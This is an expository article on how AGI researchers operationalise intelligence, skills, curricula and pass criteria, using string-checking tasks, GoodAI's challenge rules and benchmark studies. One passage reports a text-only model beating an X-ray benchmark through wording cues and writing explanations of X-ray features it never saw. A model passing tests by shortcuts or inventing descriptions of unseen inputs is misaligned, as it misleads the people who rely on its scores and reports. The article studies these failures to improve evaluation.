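# Operational definitions of intelligence in AGI research: skills, curricula and tests of reuse

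## What an operational definition of intelligence has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can handle many kinds of problems, including ones its developers never planned for. To tell whether this year's version is closer to that goal than last year's, developers need a definition of intelligence that they can apply to a running system. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condensed the definitions psychologists had proposed into what is now the best-known one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes it among the candidates. But testers cannot apply this definition to a running system as it stands, because it does not specify which environments to set up or how to add up the results.

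An operational definition ties a term to a procedure and a result, so that two people who carry out the procedure will agree on whether the term applies. For example, the psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, needed to control how hungry the rats were but could not observe hunger directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he used the time since the last feeding as his measure, which any other laboratory can repeat with a clock.

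Tolman did not believe that hunger was only the number of hours since a rat last ate, but the physicist Percy Bridgman came closer to that kind of view. Bridgman's laboratory produced pressures so high that they broke every existing gauge, which left the meaning of "pressure" in doubt until someone built a new one. In 1927 he wrote that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations". Taken literally, this makes every measurement correct by definition. Yet a sick rat may have no appetite after a day without food, and we can recognize this only because hunger means more to us than time without food. The psychologist Edwin Boring applied the literal view to intelligence in 1923 when he said that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. A developer who accepts that can never ask whether a test is bad. It is safer to treat an operational definition as provisional and revise it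 when its results stop making sense. Bridgman also warned that two procedures define two concepts until someone shows that their results agree where both apply. That warning is still useful because two tests of "intelligence" may well measure different things.

*What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, lists four operational definitions of AGI. One is a version of the Turing test in which a program has to convince half the judges that it is human during a 30-minute conversation. The others require a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar house, a robot that can enrol at a university and earn a degree, and programs that could take over economically important jobs. Each test is pass or fail, so developers whose system fails all four can't tell from the results whether a recent change improved it.

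A system can also pass a test without having the abilities the test was meant to detect. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect, although they allowed that it might rely on some trick as different from human thinking as the wheel is from the leg. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using such a trick, search, which lets a program play chess well without the general abilities people need to become good at it. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that researchers learned how to build a chess program but little about human thinking.

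### An agent that checks strings

In a simplified version of an exercise from *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017), a program learns to check strings of letters. It receives a pattern, such as AB, and a string, such as ABAB. It should answer "true" if the string contains only the pattern, repeated any number of times, and "false" otherwise. The program is the *agent*, the system under test, which receives observations and chooses actions. After a correct answer, it receives a *reward*, a number that signals how well it is doing. Whatever supplies the strings and rewards is the agent's *environment*.

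With rewards, the tester does not have to explain the goal in words, which matters when the agent does not understand language. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal with treats. The drawback, which they note, is that an agent that receives little reward may be bad at checking strings, or it may not yet have worked out that checking strings is rewarded.

A *task* is a family of related problems, and an *instance* is one problem from that family. For example, checking a string against a two-letter pattern is a task, and checking ABAB against AB and checking LKLM against LK are two instances of it. The 26 capital letters give 676 possible patterns, so the tester can draw many new instances. If the agent keeps getting them right, the tester credits it with a *skill*, which is an ability we attribute to an agent because it completes the tasks that should show it. The skill is *intrinsic*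 if the developers programmed it in and *learned* if the agent acquired it from experience.

Suppose the tester then adds harder tasks, such as one in which the string may draw on either of two patterns, AB or CD, and another in which it must contain both. A *curriculum* is a set of tasks in a full or partial order, in which later tasks should build on earlier ones. *Transfer* is the effect that training on one task has on learning or performing another, and it can help or hurt. An agent that already compares strings with one stored pattern has less to learn when a second pattern is added. But if it has also learned to reject every letter outside the first pattern, that habit will now reduce its reward. Training on the new tasks may also cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which the agent loses its old ability and starts failing on one pattern even though it can handle two.

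*Learning to learn*, or meta-learning, means getting faster at learning new tasks as one learns more of them. If our agent needed 10,000 examples for its first task and 300 for its fifth, and the fifth was no easier, it has probably learned something about how to learn. Baroni and colleagues distinguish this from one-shot learning, where a system learns a new class within a task it already knows, as when an image classifier learns to recognize a new kind of object from a few pictures. Our agent generalizes in this narrower sense when it handles the pattern LK for the first time, and generalizes across tasks when having learned the one-pattern task helps it master the two-pattern task faster.

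### Three broad definitions and what each would measure

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, string checking is one of very many environments. Another is their Two Coins Game, in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. A tester would run the agent in many such environments and combine the rewards into one score.

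Combining an agent's performance across environments into one measure is difficult. There are infinitely many possible environments, so a plain average cannot be used and some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simpler environments, but it relies on a measure of simplicity that no program can compute in general. They call turning their definition into a workable test the central challenge for future work, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also treats the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The choice of weights is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects basing the weights on Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

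Which of two agents scores higher can also depend on how long the test runs. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the first has about 900 and the second has 936. Their formula handles this through a condition on the environments, but anyone who runs a test still has to choose when to stop.

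*A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016), from the Prague company GoodAI, describes intelligence as a tool that searches for solutions to problems. It defines intelligence as the ability to acquire skills that narrow the search, diversify it and steer it towards promising areas. Its example is a newborn child who has to get to the airport. The space of possible actions is far too large for the child to stumble on a solution, but a child who has learned to crawl, then to walk and open doors, has a much smaller space left to explore. Similarly, an agent that has learned to cut a string into pieces as long as the pattern can ignore most of the rules it might otherwise try.

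A tester can't directly count the possibilities an agent has ruled out, so they need indirect measures. Rosa and Feyereisl suggest the complexity and generality of the problems an agent can solve, or the efficiency of its skills, meaning how many examples and how much computation it needs and how far it reuses what it learned before. They also concede that ruling out possibilities has a drawback, since a child who can walk will walk every time and might never discover a better way of getting somewhere.

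Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalize. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks that neither they nor their developers knew in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. The final score means little without the other quantities, because developers can increase skill with built-in knowledge or training data. In our string task, a table with only 3,380 entries holds every correct string of up to ten letters for all 676 patterns. A program that looks up its answers in the table, and answers "false" to anything missing from it, will never make a mistake on strings of that length, but the table won't help it with the two-pattern task. Chollet's own example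 is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once it was open to the public, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days.

The three definitions can rank the same agents differently. For example, one agent might come with a hand-written string checker, while another starts with nothing and learns the task from a few hundred examples. On the string task alone, the first earns more reward and so scores higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, which ignores where an ability came from. Chollet would credit the second. GoodAI would accept the hard-coded ability as a skill and ask whether the agent can build on it. Legg and Hutter also value learning, though, so the definitions are closer than this example suggests. They write that solving a hard problem at once is a matter of experience, that solving it eventually may only take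 trying a vast number of answers, and that intelligence lies in learning as quickly as the problem allows. They also prefer what psychologists call dynamic tests, in which the subject gets feedback after each problem and has to adapt, to static tests of what it already knows. Dynamic tests of humans are expensive and prone to bias from the examiner, but when the subject is a machine, a program can do the examiner's job.

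### Who wanted such a test

Between 2015 and 2017, several groups tried to build tests of this dynamic kind. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015), written at Facebook, listed what a useful machine should be able to do rather than formally defining intelligence. The machine should communicate in language and learn new concepts about as fast as a human with similar prior knowledge. For example, it should learn subtraction easily once it has mastered addition, as a person does. The paper proposed a simulated "kindergarten" with a scripted teacher. This environment would be simple enough to control but would still expose what the learning methods of the day could not do, above all store skills and combine them. Baroni and colleagues followed this up in 2017 with a concrete platform. They attributed the field's focus on narrow applications largely to the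 lack of objective ways to measure broader progress.

GoodAI wanted a test to organize its own research. *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, a 2016 workshop paper by Rosa and Feyereisl, defines a skill as the ability to complete a task and treats every task the agent cannot yet complete as a research problem. The solution may be a change to the agent's design or to the curriculum. The paper also requires the agent to reuse skills. Chess and checkers therefore count as open problems again, because programs play them well without building on earlier and simpler skills. GoodAI planned a competition on this kind of learning with a prize of millions of dollars, and the first stage was to work out what the evaluation tasks should be.

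Kristinn Thórisson, Jordi Bieger and colleagues argued in 2016 that AI needs a theory of tasks. According to Rosa and Feyereisl's summary, such a theory would let researchers compare and evaluate intelligent behavior more rigorously. GoodAI listed this theory, with a measure of how complex a learning task is, among the next steps for the field.

### What a tester has to decide

Turning these ideas into a procedure requires several choices, and the string-checking agent shows why each of them matters.

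The tester must first decide what counts as a skill. An agent that guesses at random on a true-or-false task with equal numbers of true and false instances is right half the time, so the tester has to set a threshold score and a minimum number of instances. The tester also has to argue that the instances test the ability in question rather than the size of the agent's memory, as happened with the table of 3,380 entries.

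An operational definition must also specify the tasks and their order. Rosa and Feyereisl regard generating tasks, assessing their complexity and ordering them as the central problems of any curriculum-based approach. The order matters because it rests on the prediction that the one-pattern task will help with the two-pattern task. If that prediction is wrong, an agent may show no benefit from its earlier training even if it can reuse skills.

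Testing for reuse requires a comparison, most naturally with a *baseline agent*, which is the same agent without the earlier training. If the trained agent learns the two-pattern task from fewer examples than the baseline, it has carried something over, but that may not be its pattern checker. In the Facebook exercise, the agent receives everything as a stream of single bits, so just learning to group the bits into letters would speed up every later task. A tester has to rule out that explanation before concluding that the agent reused its pattern checker, and should also check whether the agent can still do the one-pattern task.

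Comparing different agents is harder still. One agent may learn each new task quickly but forget the old ones, while another learns slowly and forgets nothing. To put them on a single scale, the tester has to decide how much forgetting to accept for a given gain in speed. Human IQ scores avoid some of this difficulty by ranking each person against a population, but Legg and Hutter see no stable population of machines to rank against, since the technology keeps changing and some machines may outperform others by orders of magnitude. On Chollet's account, if two agents started with different built-in knowledge, even a clear difference in their final scores does not show which is more intelligent.

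## Defining a skill by the tasks that show it

GoodAI published two definitions of a skill in 2016. Under the narrower one, a tester credits an agent with a skill if it completes a task. In the broader one, Rosa and Feyereisl define a skill as any assumption about a problem that narrows the search for a solution. They treat "heuristic", "strategy", "shortcut" and "trick" as synonyms for "skill" and admit that the definition is very broad. It covers everything from detecting an edge in a picture to using a language.

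As a small example of narrowing, suppose the pattern is AB and every string has four letters, each A or B. There are 16 such strings, and a rule assigns "true" or "false" to each, so there are 65,536 possible rules. If the agent splits each string into two pairs and assumes that the value depends only on which pairs match the pattern, that leaves four cases and only 16 possible rules.

We can count the remaining rules here because we wrote the assumption down, but a tester can't read them off the millions or billions of weights in a neural network. The narrower definition, from the workshop paper by Rosa and Feyereisl, avoids this difficulty because a tester can set an agent a task and see whether the agent completes it.

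The task-based definition makes skills easier to test, but it gives an agent no credit for abilities that would help with many tasks and complete none alone, such as cutting strings into pairs. The definition also does not depend on how the agent reaches its answers, so a program that looks them up in a table gets full credit. Passing the tasks therefore does not show that an agent can build on its skill.

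GoodAI defines a *learning task* as a problem whose solution helps an agent acquire a skill or helps a tester verify it. In the framework's example, the skill is anomaly detection and the task is to find a structure that does not conform to the expected one. Passing such a task is only partial evidence of the skill, because an agent that always picks the largest structure will pass whenever the anomaly is the largest. A tester who uses the same task for teaching and checking also needs separate instances for each, or the check may only measure memory.

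Passing a task also does not show whether the skill is intrinsic or learned. Rosa and Feyereisl want intrinsic skills to solve general classes of problems, and compare them to the predispositions that evolution gave humans. They expect a general agent to start with a few, such as the ability to reuse what it has learned, and to learn most of the rest, because programmers cannot foresee every situation. Adding more intrinsic skills speeds up early learning but may make the agent less universal. Testers can often tell the two kinds apart by running the agent on the task before any training. This works less well for a pretrained language model, because its training data may already include the task.

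### The pass rule of the General AI Challenge

In 2017 GoodAI ran a competition, the General AI Challenge, in which a program had to decide when an agent had passed a task. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, describe the rule, and the published code of the General AI Challenge supplies the default values. It works as follows:

1. The environment draws a new instance of the task and starts asking questions.
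2. A correct answer earns a reward and adds one to a count. A wrong answer sets the count back to zero, and a neutral response leaves it unchanged.
3. The agent solves the instance when the count reaches a set number, by default 10.
4. The solution counts as a success only if it comes within the *soft limit*. By default this is 50 questions, five times the required run, and the environment starts counting them once it has given the agent all the information it needs to answer perfectly.
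5. An agent that misses the soft limit can keep practising on the same instance until the *hard limit*, by default twice the number of questions asked so far. A solution in this extra time does not count as a success.
6. The environment keeps a second count, of successful instances in a row. A failure resets it. When it reaches the required number, which the tester sets, the agent moves on to the next task. Until then, the environment keeps drawing new instances.

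The hard limit exists because an agent may get stuck on an instance and has no way to ask for another one. The environment also doesn't signal when an instance or task changes. The agent sees only a continuous stream of bytes and rewards, so it has to notice for itself that its old answers have stopped working.

### What a guessing agent can achieve

Suppose an agent answers one true-or-false question per step by flipping a coin. If it needs 10 correct answers in a row and has 1,000 steps, it succeeds about 38.5% of the time, so a long run of rewards is weak evidence of skill without a time limit.

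The soft limit of 50 questions changes this a great deal. A run of 10 can begin with the first answer, with a probability of 1 in 1,024, or right after a wrong answer at any of 40 later points, each with a probability of 1 in 2,048. These add up to 2.05%, or 2.04% after correcting for sequences that contain more than one such run. If the tester requires three successful instances in a row, the chance that the agent passes on its first three is 0.0204 cubed, or about 1 in 120,000.

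But the agent does not have to pass on its first three instances, because the rule limits the whole evaluation to 24 hours without capping the number of instances. Given unlimited time, the coin-flipping agent is certain to pass. It would need about 120,000 instances on average, or about 12 million questions, since a failed instance normally runs to the hard limit of 100 questions. At 140 questions per second, this would take roughly a day. If a single successful instance were enough, the agent would need fewer than 5,000 questions.

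Repeating the calculation for more accurate agents shows how well the rule separates agents by accuracy. The calculation assumes that an agent's accuracy stays constant and its errors are independent.

| Answers the agent gets right | Chance of passing one instance within 50 questions | Chance of passing the first three instances | Average number of instances needed with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
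| 50% (guessing) | 2.0% | 1 in 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 80% | 72% | 37% | 6 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 3 |

The rule exposes guessers but doesn't distinguish a mediocre agent from a good one well, because with retries the agent that is right 80% of the time also passes before long. Capping the test at 100 instances would reduce the guesser's chance of ever getting three successes in a row to about 1 in 1,200. Using tasks with more possible answers also makes lucky passes less likely. An agent that picks at random among four letters has only about 1 chance in 34,000 of passing a single instance.

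### Thresholds, speed and fresh instances

A threshold shows whether an agent passed, while a graded score also shows how close it came. The two can give very different impressions of the same answers. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". In each puzzle, a model sees three pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to ten new grids. The best of the eight open-weight reasoning models they tested got 63.5% of the new grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

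If this model had the same 63.5% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. It must therefore handle some puzzles reliably and mostly fail on others, which the average doesn't show. The threshold also loses information, because it counts nine correct grids the same as none. And the threshold is stricter than the challenge's rule. An agent that is right 95% of the time gets ten out of ten only 60% of the time, but it will almost always get 10 in a row within 50 questions.

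Testers also have to decide how much speed should count. In the challenge, an agent gained nothing by improving further once it had passed a task, and the main prize was for completing all the tasks in the fewest steps. The soft limit therefore tested how fast an agent learned as well as whether it could learn. GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, an account of the round, reports that some early tasks switched instances sooner than the participants would have liked. GoodAI decided to let instances run longer in future, because the challenge was not meant to test learning from limited data.

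Mondorf and colleagues trained a small model on the three example pairs from each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. When they retrained it with 24 examples per puzzle, it solved all ten in 58%. A tester who had seen only the first result might have concluded that the model could not learn these rules.

Choosing between fixed and new instances is easier, because testers who want both fairness and novelty can generate new instances with a program and give every agent the same set. Fixed instances also make it simple to give every agent the same test, but agents and developers can memorize them. The older ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, and the same eight models averaged 54% on them and 31% on the new ones. Some of the models may have seen the old puzzles in training, although part of the gap may be because the new puzzles are harder. For example,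 the new counting puzzles show the answer in a less familiar way.

### How an agent can pass without the skill

An agent can pass a task without having the skill being tested, most simply if its developers hard-code the answer. Feyereisl and colleagues concede that someone could do this for all the public tasks in GoodAI's challenge, which is why GoodAI evaluated the agents on secret ones.

An agent can also learn a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on the test for reasons the tester did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for shortcuts by asking models to state the rule behind each of their answers to 480 of the older ConceptARC puzzles. The models received the grids as tables of numbers that stood for colors. In one puzzle, the solver has to output the color in the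 middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead stated the rule as finding the rarest numbers, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the correct answer, but it would fail if the colors were numbered differently.

OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% human participants got. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for the humans. The comparison is not quite even, because the humans saw pictures and so couldn't have exploited the numbers, and about a fifth of the rules they gave for correct answers were impossible to classify. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, although the grid followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

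The study also found the opposite error. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it produced the correct grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. A tester who looked only at the grids would have underestimated o3's grasp of the concepts, because the task also required it to read the image and write out the result. A tester can't tell from a failed task which of the necessary skills was missing.

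### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

In the third kind of case, the agent has a real skill, but not the one the test is supposed to measure. A recent example involves ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *ReXVQA* that a medical model, MedGemma, answered 83.8% correctly, while the best radiology resident they tested scored 77.3%. They presented this as a milestone in which AI surpassed experts at interpreting chest X-rays.

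In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) then trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the test's public training questions, with the images removed. They chose a model released a year before the test so that it was unlikely to know the questions already. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described features of X-rays it had never received, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

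This model had learned to exploit patterns in how the questions were worded and how the test was put together. A high score on this test is therefore not enough to show that a model can read an X-ray. Because the training gave this model an advantage the radiologists did not have, the result does not show that it has more medical knowledge than they do. The result also does not prove that MedGemma ignored the images.

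To find out how far other models depend on images, Asadi and colleagues gave four frontier models the questions from six other tests without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original scores. Guessing explains part of this, since a model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with the images would keep more than 60% of that score by guessing. But it doesn't explain all of it. On a microscopy test with five options per question, where guessing would give 20%, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them.

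A different group reached a similar conclusion by changing the images rather than only removing them. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) audits eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. The researchers replaced a patient's X-ray with one that reversed the correct answer. Four systems did use the image, yet kept about half of their originally correct answers after such a swap, when all of those answers should have changed. Another system said "yes" whatever image it was shown, which scores 100% on the part of the test where every finding was present.

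### Making a pass mean more

The X-ray studies suggest that when a skill depends on some part of the input, testers should remove or change that part and see whether the score falls. For the string-checking agent, this could mean hiding the pattern. If the agent still answers correctly, it is not comparing the string with the pattern. The result can also depend on what the model is told. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Developers who screen questions by explicitly asking a model to guess will therefore miss some that it can answer without the image.

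Testers can also discard the questions that models answer correctly without the relevant input. Asadi and colleagues removed every question in the microscopy test that any of three models had answered correctly without the images. This left only 240 of the 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing, so we should be cautious about treating it as a measure of how well the model interprets images. The filter also removes questions that a model got right by luck, and it keeps those whose wording leads models to the wrong answer. The researchers recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

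Varying a task's instances helps prevent shortcuts, because a shortcut usually depends on something that happens to stay the same. In the color puzzle, the tester could randomly reassign the numbers to the colors each time. In the string task, the tester could vary the letters, the length of the strings and the share of "true" answers. New instances are not enough, though, if the process that generates them gives them all the same flaw. ReXVQA's held-out questions were new to the text-only model, but they had the same kinds of verbal cues as the questions it was trained on.

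It helps to test each skill with several tasks, as psychologists do when they combine different tests into a battery. The tasks should share the skill and differ in as much else as possible. Mondorf and colleagues generated 100 puzzles per concept, so one containment puzzle might involve recoloring the objects inside a shape while another involves removing them. An agent with a trick for recoloring would then pass only some of the puzzles. Scoring each concept separately also reveals weaknesses that an overall average hides. The best model averaged 63.5% of grids correct overall, but got 83% right for "center" and only 36% for "same and different".

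The tester still has to decide which tasks belong together, and the agent may group them differently. When Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal states of the best model, they found that it grouped puzzles more by the operation required, such as recoloring or moving objects, than by the concept they were meant to test. They have not shown that the model relies on this grouping to solve puzzles. If it does, success on one puzzle may predict success on another better when both require recoloring than when both test containment, and "understands containment" would be the wrong name for what the model has learned.

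## Choosing the tasks and putting them in order

A curriculum can teach an agent or test it. GoodAI wanted to do both, but its requirements for a curriculum are mainly about teaching. According to Rosa and Feyereisl, a good curriculum gets the agent as quickly as possible to a state where it can keep learning by itself. It is also no more complex than necessary, and it minimizes the number of skills that programmers have to hard-code.

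These aims can conflict. If programmers hard-code the ability to split text into letters, the curriculum needs fewer tasks and training is shorter, but the agent has one more built-in skill. Rosa and Feyereisl therefore describe the search for the best curriculum as an optimization problem with several objectives, and they doubt that any single curriculum could be best for every purpose.

They divide the development of general AI into five stages:

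| Stage | What the agent can do | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since nobody has written any code yet | It does not learn yet |
| 1 | It has a few general intrinsic skills, such as the ability to acquire and reuse skills | It is ready to start |
| 2 | It has simple general skills, including a simple language and a grasp of how its world works | It imitates what a teacher shows it, corrects its errors and explores little |
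| 3 | It can reason, communicate and use specialized skills | It gets most of its feedback through language and explores efficiently by itself |
| 4 | It can do as many tasks as most humans, about as accurately | It keeps learning between assignments and improves itself |

The teacher does less at each stage, and Rosa and Feyereisl concede that nothing guarantees the agent will keep behaving as expected once the feedback stops. The stages are also too vague to serve as a test because, for example, no list of tasks or scores separates stage 2 from stage 3.

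### The five CommAI-mini task sets

Facebook's string-checking tasks, called CommAI-mini, are much more concrete. Baroni and colleagues arranged them in five sets, like the levels of a video game. In the first four, the agent receives a description and a string and has to say whether they match. In the fifth, it has to write a matching string.

| Set | Example of a description | A string that matches | What the set adds |
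|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | ABAB | Storing a pattern and checking that the string contains nothing else |
| 2 | AB or CD | ABAB | Storing several patterns at once |
| 3 | AB and CF | ABCFABAB | Checking that every pattern has appeared |
| 4 | not AB and anything | ADFCFHGHADDDB | Checking that a pattern is absent |
| 5 | AB or CD | The agent writes its own, such as CDAB | Producing a string instead of judging one |

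Tasks vary in difficulty even within set 1, because a pattern such as FJG takes more memory than C. In set 2, the agent still only has to look up each piece of the string in a list of permitted patterns. In set 3, it also has to keep track of which patterns it has seen, because the string ABAB matches "AB or CF" but not "AB and CF".

The word "anything" stands for any sequence of characters. "AB and anything" therefore matches every string that contains AB, such as FKGABJJKJKSD. Set 4 combines this with negation. The string DJFKJKJSCFDSFG matches "not AB and CF and anything" because it contains CF but not AB.

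Within each set, the agent gets the tasks in random order. Baroni and colleagues kept the tasks in the first four sets separate, rather than treating each set as one large task, to make failures easier to interpret. For example, an agent that can handle patterns of one letter but not of five may have too little memory.

They expect that an agent that can combine its skills will learn the "and" tasks faster after the "or" tasks, and the production tasks faster after the corresponding recognition tasks. These are predictions, not measured results. They also expect production to help with recognition, so there is no obvious reason to put set 5 last. Some of its tasks are very easy, because an agent can always write the shortest string that matches. For the description C, this just means copying the C.

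### Why GoodAI added micro-tasks

Even the easiest CommAI-mini task is hard for an agent that has not learned anything yet. To answer "true", the agent has to write the word followed by a period, a total of five characters of eight bits each. An agent that produces random bits has a 1 in 2<sup>40</sup> chance of doing this, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. After a wrong answer, the environment supplies the right one, but the agent cannot read it yet.

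Feyereisl and colleagues concluded that these tasks are simple only for people, who already have a lot of relevant knowledge. For the General AI Challenge, they identified the skills the tasks require and wrote a *micro-task* for each one. A task that rewards a single correct character raises the chance of succeeding by luck to 1 in 256. They also let the agent send and receive whole bytes instead of bits, so it does not have to discover where one character ends and the next begins. Mikolov and colleagues had planned a similar start for Facebook's simulated kindergarten, where the teacher first rewards the agent for repeating single characters and then moves on to words.

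Micro-tasks only help an agent that can reuse what it learned from them. If an agent passes them all but then makes no progress on the string tasks, it may be unable to reuse its skills, or the designers may have chosen the wrong micro-tasks.

### Ordering tasks by their prerequisites

The most direct way to order tasks is by what an agent must already be able to do before it can learn each one. GoodAI's roadmap is a partial order of this kind, inspired by the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development. Rosa and Feyereisl do not want developers to start in the middle of the roadmap, because the agent would have no earlier skills to reuse.

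Mikolov and colleagues at Facebook were more cautious about ordering tasks. They group tasks into levels but impose no strict order within a level, since they think difficulty would be hard to define independently of the learner. An agent can cycle through the tasks and find its own best path. *CommAI-env*, the software platform that grew out of their proposal, presents all its tasks in random order, although its designers built many of them so that solving one makes others easier.

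Working out prerequisites by hand takes a lot of labor, which is one of GoodAI's own objections to its approach. Rosa and Feyereisl estimate that an agent needs thousands or millions of learned skills for a particular domain. For each task, somebody has to decide whether it is useful, when to present it and how to judge the agent's answer. Rosa and Feyereisl warn that this work could become infeasible, especially if the agent also needs close supervision. A better-designed agent would need less teaching, but designing it would take more work.

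Rosa and Feyereisl's other objection is that the designers' ignorance may limit the agent. Their example is a child who always walks, because we teach walking and don't know how to fly. They also see an advantage in this, since an agent that prefers the skills it was taught is less likely to invent a harmful strategy. Both points assume that agents will usually stick to what they know, so developers who want the safety benefit have to accept some loss of originality.

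### Ordering tasks by a formal measure

Designers would not have to rely on their own judgment if they could calculate how complex a task is. Feyereisl and colleagues propose a measure from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how natural systems store and process information. The measure is how much of the past one has to remember to predict what happens next.

Suppose a task supplies a stream of inputs and there is a correct output at every step. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they lead to the same probabilities for all future outputs, whatever inputs come next. Anyone who wants to predict the outputs can then forget which of the two histories occurred. The *statistical complexity* of the task is the entropy of the distribution over its causal states:

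C = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the long-run share of time the process spends in state i, and the result is in bits. The following tasks are examples in which the input is a stream of random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely.

| Task | What the agent has to remember | Causal states | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the current bit | Nothing | 1 | 0 bits |
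| Repeat the bit from k steps ago | The last k bits | 2<sup>k</sup>, all equally likely | k bits |
| Running parity: say whether the number of 1s so far is odd | Whether the count is odd or even | 2, both equally likely | 1 bit |

For k = 3, the last three bits have eight possible combinations. Each has a probability of 1/8, so the entropy is 3 bits. The result also depends on the input. If 90% of the bits are 0, repeating the previous bit has a complexity of about 0.47 bits, since the agent nearly always has to remember a 0. Feyereisl and colleagues therefore suggest using the highest value over all possible inputs as an upper bound.

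Running parity needs only 1 bit of memory, but it can be much harder to learn than tasks that need more. Suppose the tester marks only every twentieth answer. Whether the correct answer has changed since the last mark depends on all 20 bits in between. An agent that doesn't know which bits matter faces 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible combinations. If its rule leaves out even one of the 20 bits, it will be right only half the time, no better than guessing. An agent that learns by trial and error therefore gets no sign that it is getting closer.

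Statistical complexity measures how much memory a finished solution needs, which can differ greatly from how hard the solution is to find. Repeating the bit from 20 steps ago needs 20 bits of memory, but an agent that suspects it has to repeat an earlier bit can soon find the right one by trying each position in turn. Parity has a statistical complexity of 1 bit whether or not the tester marks every answer, but marking every answer makes it easy to learn, because the agent only has to notice that the correct answer changes after a 1 and stays the same after a 0.

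It can still be useful for tasks that differ mainly in how much the agent has to remember. A two-letter pattern takes about 9.4 bits to store and a three-letter pattern about 14.1. Two different two-letter patterns take about 18 bits, and tracking which of them have appeared adds at most 2 more. This order roughly matches that of the first three CommAI-mini sets. Feyereisl and colleagues drew state diagrams for a few of the challenge's tasks and suggested comparing such diagrams to see how much structure two tasks share. They left calculating the tasks' complexities for future work.

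### The call for a task theory

Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), a group centered at Reykjavik University, wanted a much broader theory. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, they compare AI researchers with aircraft engineers. An engineer can change the wind speed in a simulation and understand how this affects the airplane, because physics connects the two. AI researchers choose most of their tasks case by case and have no general account of how one task relates to another.

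Thórisson and colleagues list six things that a theory of tasks should make possible:

1. comparing tasks, whether or not they are similar
2. describing tasks more abstractly or more concretely
3. estimating the time, energy and other resources a task takes
4. measuring aspects of complexity, such as how much the agent can observe and how late its feedback arrives
5. breaking tasks down into parts
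6. building new tasks by combining or varying old ones

A designer with such a theory could make a task slightly harder in a known way. The theory would cover the task, the environment and the agent's body, but not the agent's mind, so that testers are less likely to confuse properties of the task with properties of the learner.

One idea from Thórisson and colleagues is to divide the number of action sequences that solve a task by the number of all possible sequences. This gives the chance that an agent acting at random will succeed. When one task follows another, the two chances multiply, so a designer can calculate the value for a long task from its parts. The chance of writing "true.", for example, is the product of five factors of 1/256, one for each character. But the result applies to an agent that does not learn. They acknowledge that the designer would also need a theory of learning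 to predict how long a learning agent will take, and they wrote in 2016 that work on a full task theory had only just begun.

### Ordering tasks by the learner's progress

Designers can also let the order of tasks depend on how the agent is doing. OpenAI tried this in the video game Minecraft, where players need simple items to make more advanced ones. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues asked the agent for one of 107 items at a time and gave it five minutes to get each one. They counted an item as learned if the agent succeeded at least 5% of the time.

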